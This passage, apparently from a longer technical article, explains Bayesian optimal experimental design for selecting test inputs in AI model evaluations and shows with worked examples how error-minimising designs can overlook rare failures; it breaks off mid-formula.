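# Choosing test inputs for a model evaluation by Bayesian optimal design: do plans that minimise error miss rare failures?

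## What is Bayesian optimal design, and what does it choose in a model evaluation?

Bayesian optimal design is a statistical method for planning experiments. Before collecting any data, the planner expresses existing knowledge about the unknown quantities as a probability distribution and writes a formula for how valuable each possible result would be. The planner then runs the experiment with the highest expected value. Researchers have used the method in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. People who test AI models now use it too, since they have far more questions for a model than they can ask.

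Evaluating a model can be expensive. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the evaluator runs every item repeatedly. Five runs per item would take one million calls for a single model. In some benchmarks where the model works through a long task with tools, a single task uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Grading also costs money, since it often requires human raters or a second language model as judge. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind framework for cheaper evaluation, observe that teams often respond by testing on a smaller sample, which may estimate the average less accurately and leave out rare but critical failures.

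The evaluator has a pool of candidate test inputs (prompts, tasks or scenarios) and a budget, the number of runs or graded outputs that the money will cover. Each run gets a score, often just pass or fail, where a failure is an output that the evaluation's rule classes as harmful or wrong. Each input then has a failure probability, the chance that one run on it fails. The failure rate is the average of those probabilities over the inputs that the evaluator expects the model to receive in use. A design is a plan for which test inputs to run and how many times to run each.

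The usual design runs every input equally often. This is easy to administer and defend, but it can be a poor way to find rare failures. If one run in a thousand fails, 500 random runs contain no failure about 61% of the time.

### The expected-utility rule

The symbol θ stands for the unknown quantities that matter, such as the failure probability of every input in the pool. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution expressing what the evaluator believes about θ before the test. The likelihood, p(y | θ, d), is the probability of results y if the evaluator carries out design d and θ is the true value. After the test, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to give the posterior, p(θ | y, d), which expresses what the evaluator should now believe about θ.

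None of this favours one design over another yet. For that the evaluator needs a utility function u(d, y, θ), a number for how good it is to have carried out d and seen y when θ is the truth. At the planning stage nobody knows y or θ, so the rule averages over both:

$$U(d)=\iint u(d,y,\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,d)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta\,dy,\qquad d^{*}=\arg\max_{d}\,U(d).$$

The best design, d*, is the one with the highest expected utility among all those that the budget allows.

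In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that experimenters should maximise the expected gain in Shannon information, a measure of how much a result narrows down θ. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) notes that Lindley did not base this proposal on decision theory; José Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. The general rule, which lets the experimenter choose the utility, comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Lindley (1972). Chaloner and Verdinelli's 1995 review, *Bayesian Experimental Design*, made that rule the framework for the whole field and derived many older design criteria from it as special cases. Chaloner and Verdinelli could name only one case study in which somebody had formally planned a real experiment this way beforehand, and most realistic problems remained too hard to compute until faster machines and better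 algorithms arrived.

### What the utility can be

A common utility is negative squared error, which is minus the squared distance between the true θ and the evaluator's best estimate, the posterior mean. Maximising its expected value amounts to minimising the expected variance of the posterior, as *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) sets out. The other standard choice is Lindley's information gain, log p(θ | y, d) − log p(θ). Its average is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) stresses that θ here need not be a model parameter. The planner can instead seek information about a future prediction or the location of a function's maximum.

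An evaluator can value precision or information for the decision it supports, rather than for its own sake. *Experimental Design for Operational Utility* (Ferry, 2023) takes this approach, under which extra precision that would not change the decision has no value. In its example, a system either hits or misses. The tester describes the hit probability with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that behave like counts of hits and misses. After each test, the tester adds one to the matching count, then accepts the system, rejects it or tests again. One version of the utility is 20 if the distribution puts at least 95% probability on a hit rate above 0.8, and −10 otherwise.

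For model evaluation, the important distinction is between error-minimising utilities, which reward a small expected squared error in predicted scores or in an estimated average, and discovery utilities, which reward finding failures, sometimes with extra weight for severity or variety.

Chaloner and Verdinelli give an example of how much the choice of utility can change the way a budget is divided. An experimenter with little prior knowledge must divide a fixed number of observations among ten groups, one of which is a control. If the utility is squared error in the differences between each group and the control, the control gets a quarter of the observations. If the utility is information about all ten group means, the control gets a tenth, the same share as every other group. The groups, budget and statistical model are the same in both calculations.

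The prior can change the allocation of runs just as much. When the prior for one group is precise enough, both of those utilities may assign the group no observations, so any conclusion about it rests on the prior alone. Chaloner and Verdinelli concede that some experimenters would not call this an experiment. Their point matters for an evaluator who is sure in advance that a class of prompts is safe, because the design will then allocate the runs to other prompts.

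### Computing it by simulation

The double integral rarely has a closed form. Overstall and Woods (2015), in *Bayesian Design of Experiments using Approximate Coordinate Exchange*, replace it with a Monte Carlo approximation, an average over B simulated experiments:

$$\tilde U(d)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{l=1}^{B}u(d,y_l,\theta_l).$$

For a given design the steps are:

1. Draw a value θ from the prior and treat it as the truth.
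2. Simulate the results y that the design would produce if it were.
3. Update the prior with those simulated results and compute the utility.
4. Repeat B times and average.

Suppose an evaluator knows nothing about one group of test inputs, so the prior for its failure probability is uniform between 0 and 1. To estimate the value of a single run, the evaluator repeatedly draws a failure probability from this prior and simulates the run. The first draw is 0.3 and the simulated run passes, so the posterior mean is 1/3, the squared error is about 0.001 and the utility is about −0.001. The second draw is 0.8 and the simulated run fails, so the posterior mean is 2/3 and the squared error is about 0.018. Over many draws, the average utility approaches about −0.056. Without a run, the expected squared error would be about 0.083, so the run reduces it by about 0.028.

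Larger problems need more computation for two reasons. First, squared error and information gain in step 3 both depend on the posterior, which has to be computed for each simulated data set. Rainforth and colleagues describe estimators that nest a second simulation inside the first, and a shortcut for results that take only a few values, such as a single pass or fail. Second, there can be too many designs to check them all. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 different inputs from a pool of 1,000, so practical algorithms improve a design one element at a time, or build it up by adding whichever input helps most next.

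The simulation used to compare designs can miss rare failures. Suppose the prior gives a probability of one in a thousand that some group of inputs is dangerous. A simulation with 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of including no case in which the group is dangerous, and the planner then ranks the designs as if the danger did not exist. More draws fix this problem, but they do not correct a wrong prior or likelihood. Overstall and colleagues regard that as the method's more fundamental weakness, because a design can fit an assumed model very closely when the model is badly wrong. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that simple heuristics may do better where nobody can build an accurate model.

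### Fixed and sequential designs

A fixed design sets every run before any results come in, while a sequential design uses the results so far to choose the next test input, with the latest posterior serving as the prior. Rainforth and colleagues consider sequential designs usually more effective, since each choice draws on more information. The traditional sequential method maximises the gain from the next run alone. Huan and colleagues survey newer methods that plan several steps together but need much more computation. A pilot is a compromise between fixed and sequential design, in which the results of a small first round of runs guide how the rest of the budget is used.

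Pilditch's software, optstop, is sequential in a restricted sense: it keeps every item eligible and decides only when to stop repeating it. The tool stops when the 97% credible interval (the range that holds the quantity with 97% posterior probability) becomes narrower than a chosen width, such as 0.05, or when further runs barely narrow it. Pilditch tried this in nine settings with about 200 items and ten repetitions each. The rule would have removed between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the overall scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

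Pilditch acknowledges that those savings carry a risk of stopping before a rare but important event appears. A model that succeeds at a task on 1% of attempts is fundamentally different from one that never succeeds, and if the task is dangerous, detecting that difference may be the main purpose of the test. The software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold whenever estimated performance falls below 1%. The lowest success rate among the nine settings was about 5%, so the headline savings don't measure how well this safeguard works. Pilditch examines that in a separate analysis.

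### Surrogate models and the Gaussian process

So far, a run on one group or input has given the evaluator no information about any other. That is unworkable for a large pool, because most of its inputs are never run. A surrogate model is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts how the evaluated model will score on those inputs.

The usual surrogate is the Gaussian process. It gives every input x a predicted score μ(x) and a variance that measures uncertainty, and it links inputs through a covariance k(x, x′), which is large when two inputs tend to score alike. Suppose the evaluator runs input x₁ and records the score y₁, with noise variance σ². The posterior mean and variance at any other input x are then

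$$\mu_1(x)=\mu(x)+\frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\,\bigl(y_1-\mu(x_1)\bigr),\qquad v_1(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

With more runs, the fractions become matrix expressions, but the update works the same way. Suppose the score is the severity of an error between 0 and 1, the prior predicts 0.2 everywhere with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise variance is 0.01. A single run on x₁ then scores 0.7. For an input whose severity has a correlation of 0.8 with that of x₁, the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.52 and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. For an input with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction rises only to 0.24 and the standard deviation hardly changes.

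The recorded score y₁ appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If x₁ had scored a harmless 0.2, the standard deviation at its close neighbour would still have dropped to 0.14. Huan and colleagues derive this property for linear models with normal noise in general, and Huang and colleagues use it to work out whole batches of test inputs before seeing any scores when their aim is an accurate average. The property depends on holding the covariance and the noise fixed. It also results partly from assuming normal noise, which pass-or-fail scores do not have.

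ProEval estimates the covariance from earlier models' scores on the same questions or, for questions without such scores, from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content. Either way, the surrogate relies on the assumption that the new model fails roughly where similar models or similar prompts suggest it will. The selection rule, which most papers call an acquisition function, is the formula that uses the surrogate's predictions and uncertainties to choose the next test input.

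### Three aims that call for different inputs

An evaluator may want to predict the score of each input, to estimate the overall failure rate, or to find failures. Each aim has its own utility, and careful papers treat them separately, though people often mean all three when they speak of "testing the model". *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that planning for the quantity one finally needs, such as a component's failure probability, can lead to very different experiments from planning to learn a model's parameters.

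*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a design intended for prediction, but the design selects which models to evaluate rather than which inputs to use. It minimises the average variance of the predicted limit of model capability across levels of training compute, and comes close to the full-data result with about 20% of the evaluation budget.

Estimating an average is a different problem. *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Oates, Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) reviews a classical case where the goal is to estimate the area under an unknown curve with squared-error loss. Under a standard random-walk prior, the best points to measure are evenly spaced, regardless of where the curve peaks.

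Huang and colleagues use the same Gaussian process for the last two aims but give each its own selection rule. If f(x) is the severity score of input x and p(x) is how often x occurs in use, the average is the single number S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx, and the failures are the region of the input space where f(x) ≥ λ for some threshold λ.

In a small invented example, the three aims lead to different choices. The pool has three groups of test inputs, and the evaluator has one run left. Everyday requests make up 95% of use, and earlier tests suggest a failure probability near 5%. Requests in an untested language make up 3%, and their failure probability has a uniform prior. Prompts from a known family of attacks make up 2%, and the model's predecessor failed on about 80% of them. Each prior is a Beta distribution with mean m and a weight equal to n earlier runs, where n is 20 for the everyday requests,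 2 for the new language and 20 for the attacks. One more run on a group then lowers the expected squared error in that group's failure probability by m(1 − m)/(n + 1)². The expected reduction in squared error for the overall failure rate is that amount multiplied by the square of the group's share of use.

| Group | Share of use | Expected drop in squared error: group's own failure probability | Expected drop in squared error: overall failure rate | Chance that the run shows a failure |
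|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 95% | 0.00011 | **0.000097** | 5% |
| Untested language | 3% | **0.028** | 0.000025 | 50% |
| Known attack family | 2% | 0.00036 | 0.00000015 | **80%** |

An evaluator who wants an accurate prediction for every group runs a prompt in the untested language. One who wants to estimate the overall failure rate runs an everyday request, because such requests make up a large enough share of use to outweigh everything else, even though there is a 95% chance that the run will show no failure. One who wants to find a failure runs an attack, and learns almost nothing about the overall rate. This last choice also depends on which failures the utility counts. If it counts only new kinds of failure, another success for a familiar attack adds nothing, and the evaluator may choose the untested language instead.

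## Which inputs are chosen when the aim is to predict every score accurately?

After the test, an evaluator who wants an accurate prediction for every input reports one number, a, as the estimate of each true score f(x). Given the data, the expected squared error of that number has two parts:

$$E\bigl[(f(x)-a)^2\mid \text{data}\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x)\mid\text{data}\bigr)+\bigl(E[f(x)\mid\text{data}]-a\bigr)^2.$$

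Reporting the posterior mean makes the second part zero. The first part, the posterior variance, does not depend on a, so minimising the error means choosing inputs that minimise this variance summed over the pool. Statisticians call such a design A-optimal.

The calculations below also use the identity that the expected variance after a run equals the variance before it minus the variance of the posterior mean, calculated before the result is known. By this measure, a run is more useful the more its result could change the predictions.

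### Why a failure does not change the plan

As the variance formula for a Gaussian process showed, with fixed settings (a known covariance and noise level) a run on input x lowers the variance at any other input x′ by k(x, x′)²/(k(x, x) + σ²), whatever the score. The planner therefore doesn't need to average over possible scores. *Non-intrusive optimal experimental design for large-scale nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems* (2024) makes the same simplification for sensor placement, where the expectation over possible data drops out of the criterion in the linear Gaussian case.

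In *Efficient Estimation of Unfactorizable Systematic Uncertainties*, Romero, Cranmer and Whiteson (2025) use the property to plan particle physics simulations. To value a candidate input, they add a made-up result there, equal to the current prediction, and compute the relative fall in total variance across a grid of reference points. Any other made-up result would give the candidate the same value, as long as the settings are held fixed.

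The effect on failures can be seen in an invented pool of 900 ordinary requests and 10 near-identical prompts about one unusual subject. Severity scores have a correlation of 0.5 among the ordinary requests and 0.9 among the unusual prompts, and scores in one group are unrelated to those in the other. As in the earlier example, the prior predicts a severity of 0.2 everywhere with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise variance is 0.01. One run on an ordinary request lowers the total variance by 7.2, because it slightly reduces uncertainty about the other 899. One run on an unusual prompt lowers it by 0.27.

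If the evaluator always takes the run with the largest reduction, the first nine runs go to ordinary requests and the tenth to an unusual prompt. If the tenth run has the worst possible severity, 1.0, the prediction for the other nine unusual prompts rises from 0.2 to 0.78. The next 19 runs still go to ordinary requests, and the evaluator returns to the unusual prompts only at run 30, the same as after a harmless answer. Because the choices don't depend on the results, the evaluator could have listed all 30 before starting.

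The arithmetic is correct. The evaluator asked for small errors, and a prediction of 0.78 is no less precise than a prediction of 0.2. Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, reaches the same conclusion for regression models and regards it as a basic limitation where rare extreme events matter. Under this criterion, the planner keeps sampling input directions that don't affect the output, as long as they remain uncertain.

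### Spreading out, and stepping over

A run lowers the variance most at inputs similar to it, so a second run close to the first adds little, and the best plan spreads the tests out. *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs*, from Robert Gramacy's textbook on surrogate models, computes such designs for 25 points in a square. The points are well spaced and sit a little away from the edges, because a point on the edge has neighbours on one side only. The planner can concentrate points in some regions by giving those regions more weight in the average, but has to choose the weights from prior knowledge.

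The chosen inputs tend strongly to spread out, but this is not guaranteed. *Clusterization in D-optimal designs* (2020) considers inferring the initial state of a physical system from later measurements, where an information-based criterion puts some sensors in almost the same place.

Whether a spread-out plan misses a small failing region depends on the length scale, the distance over which the surrogate treats scores as similar. Take inputs along a line, with a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²) at distance d and a length scale ℓ of 0.2. The evaluator tests two inputs 0.2 apart, without noise, and both score 0. Halfway between them, the surrogate predicts a severity of about zero with a standard deviation of 0.035. If a narrow band of prompts there has a severity of 0.7, the true value is about twenty standard deviations from the prediction. The variance rule is unlikely to test the gap, because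 the surrogate assigns it almost no uncertainty.

*A Locally Adaptive Bayesian Cubature Method* (2019) points out that, in methods of this kind, the posterior variance can be arbitrarily small while the actual error is arbitrarily large. The variance measures uncertainty under the assumed covariance, without checking whether that covariance is correct.

### Re-estimating the settings

Few people know the length scale in advance, so they estimate it from the results and update it as they test. The scores then affect the plan through this estimate. If a severe failure turns up right beside a harmless answer, the estimated length scale shrinks and the uncertainty between tested points grows. But the usual model applies one length scale to the whole input space, so the uncertainty grows everywhere, and later tests become denser across the whole space instead of gathering around the failure.

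In *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, Krause and Guestrin study when it is better to choose measurement locations as results arrive than to fix them in advance, and they bound the difference between the two approaches. One application is river monitoring. When the surrogate's settings are unknown, they balance measurements that help estimate the settings against measurements that are nearly optimal once the settings are roughly known. They also extend the method to surrogates whose covariance varies from place to place. This extension is more useful for rare failures, because the surrogate's uncertainty can then be higher in one region without rising in all the others.

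Re-estimation can also make things worse. Gramacy demonstrates sequential design on a function that is nearly zero along the edges of a square and varies only inside it. The first 12 points are random and well spread. In some repetitions they miss so much of the interior that the fitted surrogate treats the variation as noise and has a long length scale. The variance is then highest at the edges, so the next test goes there and returns nearly zero, which supports the same fit. In the bad cases the loop almost never tests the interior. Gramacy works around this by forbidding long length scales, which assumes in advance that small features may exist. An evaluator who suspects narrow pockets of failure could do the same, but would need many more runs before any prediction had low uncertainty.

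Spreading out the pilot inputs carries a related risk. Gramacy warns that when few pairs of inputs are close together, the estimated length scale tends to be long, which makes small pockets of failure look implausible under the surrogate.

### Pass-or-fail scores

Many evaluations record only a pass or a failure, and here the result does matter. Take again a Beta prior with mean m and weight n for a group's failure probability. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 1). One more run fails with probability m, which raises the mean by (1 − m)/(n + 1), or passes with probability 1 − m, which lowers the mean by m/(n + 1). By the second identity above, the expected drop in variance is the average square of those two movements:

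$$m\,\frac{(1-m)^2}{(n+1)^2}+(1-m)\,\frac{m^2}{(n+1)^2}=\frac{m(1-m)}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The numerator is largest at m = 0.5. With equal n, the gain from a run is about 25 times as large for a group expected to fail half the time as for one expected to fail 1% of the time (0.25 against 0.0099).

The final split of the budget is less lopsided, because each run on a group raises its n and makes the next run there less valuable. In *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020) minimise the total error by making the number of labels from group g proportional to √(p_g θ_g(1 − θ_g)), where p_g is the group's share of the inputs and θ_g is its true accuracy. For two groups of equal size, one that fails half the time gets about five times as many runs as one that fails 1% of the time. Because θ_g is unknown beforehand, they repeatedly draw a plausible value for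 each group from its posterior, label an example from the group with the best expected reward under those values, and update that group's posterior. They use a different reward when the task is to find the least accurate group.

Unlike in the Gaussian case, an observed failure makes the rule more likely to choose further runs from the same group. For a group with a mean failure rate of 1% and a prior weight of 100, one failure raises the mean to about 2% and nearly doubles the value of the next run there. With a prior weight of only 2, the same failure would raise the mean to 34% and the value of the next run almost thirteenfold. But this depends on observing a first failure, and the rule gives the group few runs in which one could occur.

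Part of the problem is that squared error treats a miss of one percentage point as equally bad everywhere, so reporting 0% for a true 1% counts the same as reporting 50% for a true 51%. Most people who test for dangerous behaviour would disagree. If the evaluator divides each group's squared error by m² to measure relative error, the advantage reverses, and a run on the group at 1% reduces the error 99 times as much as a run on the group at 50%. This utility still minimises error, but it favours testing for rare failures because the evaluator has decided that small probabilities deserve precise estimates.

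### Does information gain avoid the problem?

Using Lindley's information gain instead of an error criterion changes little for a Gaussian process, even though it rewards surprise. The information from one run at x is ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²), where v(x) is the current variance, and again the formula contains no scores. The information-based designs in *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs* look much like the variance-minimising ones but have more points on the edges. Sapsis finds that the usual information criterion, like the error criterion, does not depend on the observed outputs when the noise level is known, and can depend on them only very weakly when it is unknown.

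With pass-or-fail scores the answer is different. The expected information from a run is H(m) − E[H(θ)], where θ is the group's failure probability and H the entropy of a single pass-or-fail outcome. For the Beta prior this has an exact value, and the preference for evenly balanced groups shrinks a great deal:

| Prior weight n of both groups | Value of a run at m = 0.5 relative to m = 0.01, by squared error | The same ratio, by information gain |
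|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.2 |

Information gain depends on the proportion by which a distribution narrows. The distribution for a rare failure is already narrow in absolute terms, so narrowing it further reduces squared error only slightly but yields nearly the full information gain once the prior has enough weight.

Two things limit this advantage. First, one run can't provide more information than the entropy of its outcome, which is 1 bit at m = 0.5 but 0.08 bits at m = 0.01 and about 0.01 bits at m = 0.001. Second, almost all of the expected gain for a rare failure comes from the small chance that the run fails. With m = 0.01 and n = 10, that 1% chance accounts for about 97% of the expected information. A planner who estimates the gain from a few dozen simulated runs may well simulate no failures and so miss this part of the gain.

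Information gain is also symmetrical between failure and success, so a group that fails 1% of the time scores the same as one that fails 99% of the time if their priors have equal weight. Compared with squared error, it moves runs towards groups where either outcome is rare, but it gives no extra weight to harmful outcomes.

Zhong and colleagues seek information about the quantity that is finally needed. They note that an experiment never gives more information about a quantity computed from the parameters than about the parameters themselves. If the quantity is the average score under a Gaussian process, the information gained about it is half the logarithm of the ratio of its old variance to its new variance. Ranking single runs by this information therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how little variance they leave in the average.

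### Bayesian quadrature: aiming at the average

Quadrature is an old word for computing an area or an integral. In Bayesian quadrature, a Gaussian process describes the unknown function, and the planner picks inputs that minimise the posterior variance of its average, without asking for accuracy at each input. For a pool of M inputs that represents expected use, the rule picks the x with the largest

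$$\frac{c(x)^2}{k(x,x)+\sigma^2},\qquad c(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}k(x_j,x).$$

Here c(x) is the covariance between the score of x and the average score over the pool. This rule adds up the covariances between x and the inputs in the pool before squaring, whereas the rule for predicting every score squares each covariance before adding. As a result, inputs that have little in common with the rest of the pool lose nearly all their value.

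In the invented pool of 900 ordinary requests and 10 unusual prompts, the first run on an ordinary request is worth 27 times as much as the first run on an unusual prompt when the aim is to predict every score, and about 2,450 times as much when the aim is to estimate the average. The first run on an unusual prompt is in tenth place when the aim is to predict every score and in ninety-fifth place when it is to estimate the average.

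Here too, even surprising function values never change the schedule of inputs, as Briol, Oates and colleagues (2015) remark in *Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature*. They also show that the posterior variance equals the square of the worst-case error over a class of functions fixed by the covariance. This guarantee covers only functions in the class up to a fixed size, so it may not cover a tall, narrow spike, which has a very large size under a covariance with a long length scale.

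*Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods* (2019) gives a condition under which choosing points in advance works as well as choosing them adaptively. If the class of possible functions is convex and symmetric (−f is possible whenever f is), the planner can find optimal points without looking at any values. Severity scores break the symmetry because they can't fall below zero. When the surrogate enforces this constraint, its variance depends on the observed values, and Briol and colleagues note that choosing points one at a time then generally beats choosing them all in advance. This gives an evaluator worried about rare failures a reason to doubt the convenient Gaussian assumption, though these methods still aim to estimate an integral rather than to find failures.

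### What ProEval's accuracy rests on

ProEval estimates a model's average score by Bayesian quadrature. Its prior can come from earlier models' scores. The prior mean for a question is then those models' average score on it, and two questions have high covariance if the same models tended to fail on both. Huang and colleagues tested the method on 16 models and nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 items, covering mathematics, reasoning, law and toxic content detection. The usual budget was 1% of a benchmark's items, or 7 to 20 runs.

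The main result is for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the benchmarks, where competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many runs as ProEval to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. ProEval with the score-based prior often needed only one or two runs. That is too few to measure an error rate, so in those cases almost all of the estimate came from the earlier models.

The published errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over all nine benchmarks, show separately how much the prior and the selection rule contribute. Random sampling without a surrogate has an average error of 0.067.

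| Source of the prior | Average error, inputs picked at random | Average error, inputs picked by the variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' scores on the same items | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| Text embeddings, tuned on past results | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Text embeddings, untuned | 0.092 | 0.106 |

A prior from other models' scores gives most of the improvement over random sampling even without careful choice of inputs, and choosing them by the variance rule gives a useful further reduction in error. With either embedding prior, picking inputs by the rule gave a larger average error than picking them at random. These differences are rough, because the rule always makes the same choices and the right-hand column therefore has only one run per benchmark. Still, the pattern is expected, since the rule relies entirely on the covariance and a poor covariance leads it to pick the wrong inputs. Huang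 and colleagues write that the ProEval variants consistently outperform all baselines, but their figures support this only for the score-based prior.

When each benchmark was treated as entirely new, so only embeddings were available, the untuned version beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks. Its average error, 0.071, was still slightly worse than that of random sampling because it did badly on the other three.

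Unsuitable source models increase error more than missing ones do. When Huang and colleagues built the prior for a mathematics benchmark from pairs of models, the worst pairs produced errors up to 100 times larger than the best. They therefore propose grouping models by their pattern of scores on other benchmarks, using only sources from the target's own group, and giving no estimate if that group has fewer than three models. Estimates can be poor for an outlier such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model whose score pattern differs from the rest. Even with the score-based prior and the variance rule, its estimation error was larger than with random sampling on four of the seven benchmarks it could take.

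The normal noise model is also a compromise, since nearly all these scores are 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues tried a surrogate designed for binary outcomes, which requires approximate calculations. On the reasoning benchmark StrategyQA, its error was 0.165, against 0.011 for the standard version. The binary surrogate would let results influence the plan, but in this trial it was too inaccurate to be useful to somebody who wanted only the average.

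If every earlier model passed a question, the score-based prior gives it a failure score of exactly zero. Because the earlier scores on it do not vary, the covariance formula also gives it no variance and no covariance with any other question. Running it therefore has no value under the variance rule, and results on other questions cannot change its prediction. Unanimous passes will be common when the prior rests on a handful of capable models, and the abstention rule allows as few as three. Suppose such questions make up half of a benchmark and a new model fails 2% of them. Those failures add one percentage point to the true failure rate but nothing to the estimate, and the rule gives no reason to run the questions that would reveal them.

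## Does a design that allows for corrupted outputs also find rare failures?

The calculations so far assume that every recorded score is right apart from a little random noise. Real records also contain corrupted outputs, which don't match what the model did. For example, a grader may misread an answer, or a logging error may cut it short. An evaluator can allow for this in the plan. The closest worked example is a method from environmental monitoring that protects predictions from bad data but is not meant to find rare events.

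Buchhorn, Mengersen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design for Sampling Anomalous Spatio-Temporal Data*, choose where to put sensors when some of the readings will be faulty. They want accurate predictions at places without a sensor, and an automatic check that removes faulty readings while keeping good ones. To value one placement, they repeat these steps many times:

1. Simulate the true readings at the sensor sites.
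2. Add a large error to a few readings chosen at random. These are the anomalies.
3. Run an anomaly detector and remove the readings it flags.
4. Predict the values at the other sites from the cleaned data.

The utility multiplies two averages over these simulations:

$$U(d)=E\!\left[\frac{1}{\text{RMSE}}\right]\times E\!\left[\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right].$$

RMSE is the root mean squared error of the predictions, so the first factor is the inverse prediction error. The second is specificity, the share of normal readings that the detector doesn't flag (TN is the number of normal readings it leaves unflagged, and FP is the number it flags by mistake). Because the factors are multiplied, a 1% fall in either lowers the product by the same amount. But specificity differs by only a few per cent between good placements, while the inverse error can differ threefold, so prediction accuracy mostly determines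 where the sensors go.

### Two case studies and three designs

The first study places six sensors in a two-dimensional area and uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate. Its detector averages the readings of each sensor's nearest neighbours and flags the sensor if its own reading differs from that average by more than three standard deviations. The second study places 14 sensors on a simulated river network of 300 segments, takes readings at 50 times and predicts values at 56 other locations. Faults in this study can last for several readings. Its detector, Oddstream, summarises each sensor's whole series and flags a series that would be improbable among normal ones. The surrogate's prediction then replaces the flagged series.

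For each level of contamination, Buchhorn and colleagues compare three designs. The combined design maximises the product above, the error-minimising design maximises the inverse prediction error alone, and the specificity design maximises specificity alone. Each cell below gives specificity first and then sensitivity, the share of true anomalies that the detector flags.

| Study | Anomalous readings | Combined design | Error-minimising design | Specificity design |
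|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sites | 1% | 99.3% / 67.7% | 97.9% / **81.8%** | 99.5% / 70.2% |
| Six sites | 5% | 97.1% / 80.4% | 95.3% / **83.0%** | 97.9% / 75.3% |
| Six sites | 10% | 94.0% / 77.7% | 92.6% / **80.5%** | 95.3% / 76.6% |
| River | 0.6% | 99.1% / 91.2% | 98.5% / **91.9%** | 99.8% / 89.4% |
| River | 6.5% | 98.2% / 93.4% | 96.5% / **94.0%** | 98.4% / 93.5% |
| River | 16.5% | 97.8% / 96.5% | 96.9% / **97.0%** | 99.8% / 95.1% |

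The combined design loses little accuracy when there are anomalies to remove. With 10% anomalies in the six-site study, its inverse error (higher is better) was 5.84, against 5.90 for the error-minimising design and 2.73 for the specificity design, which clusters its sensors. Leaving the anomalies in the data cut the error-minimising design's figure to 4.61, so removing them is worthwhile. On the river, the combined design lost more accuracy when there were no anomalies, with an inverse error of 9.43 against 10.65 for the error-minimising design.

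The error-minimising design had the highest sensitivity in all six contaminated scenarios. It led the combined design by 14 percentage points in one six-site scenario, by two to three points in the other two, and by less than one point in the river scenarios.

At 1% contamination, 90,000 simulated readings contain about 900 anomalies. With the error-minimising design, the detector flags about 736 of them and 1,871 normal readings. With the combined design, it flags about 609 anomalies and 624 normal readings. The error-minimising design produces about ten extra false alarms for each extra anomaly it catches. Buchhorn and colleagues prefer to avoid those false alarms, because each one removes a good reading and may send somebody to a remote river to inspect a working sensor.

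They also warn that too much emphasis on specificity can lead to missed critical anomalies, and suggest that accuracy, the share of all readings classified correctly, may be a better measure for cases such as extreme weather. Accuracy wouldn't help with rare events, because at 1% contamination a detector that never flags anything is 99.0% accurate. That matches the combined design and exceeds the error-minimising design's 97.7%.

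### Why the error-minimising design flags more

The combined utility does not directly reward catching an anomaly. A missed anomaly lowers the utility only if it makes a prediction worse, while every false alarm lowers the specificity factor, so the utility favours placements where the detector rarely flags anything.

Error-minimising plans also spread sensors out, so each sensor has less similar neighbours. For small faults, this works much like lowering the threshold, raising both detections and false alarms. Suppose the six-site detector compares a sensor with a single neighbour. If their normal readings are unrelated, the difference exceeds three standard deviations in 3.4% of cases with no fault. If the readings have a correlation of 0.8, this happens about twice in a million. A fault that shifts the reading by two standard deviations triggers a flag 24% of the time with the unrelated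 neighbour and 6% of the time with the similar one.

The effect reverses for large faults. The detector flags a shift of five standard deviations 92% of the time with the unrelated neighbour and 99.9% of the time with the similar one. Spacing therefore explains the extra false alarms better than the extra detections. Some of the 14-point gap may come from the threshold, which the detector sets for each design from a separate set of only 100 training draws.

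In one demonstration, Buchhorn and colleagues start from a random layout and move one sensor closer to a second sensor that often raises false alarms. Specificity rises from 96.4% to 97.8%, but the detector misses more anomalies, and the combined utility falls from 5.59 to 4.98.

### Faults that no placement can seek out

Sensitivity does not show whether an error-minimising plan is good at finding rare failures, because it measures only the share of anomalies detected among those that have already occurred at the chosen sites. Buchhorn and colleagues assign anomalies independently of location, so at 1% contamination six sensors average 0.06 anomalies per round wherever they are placed.

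In a model evaluation, the expected number of failures found is

$$\sum_i n_i\,\theta_i\,s_i,$$

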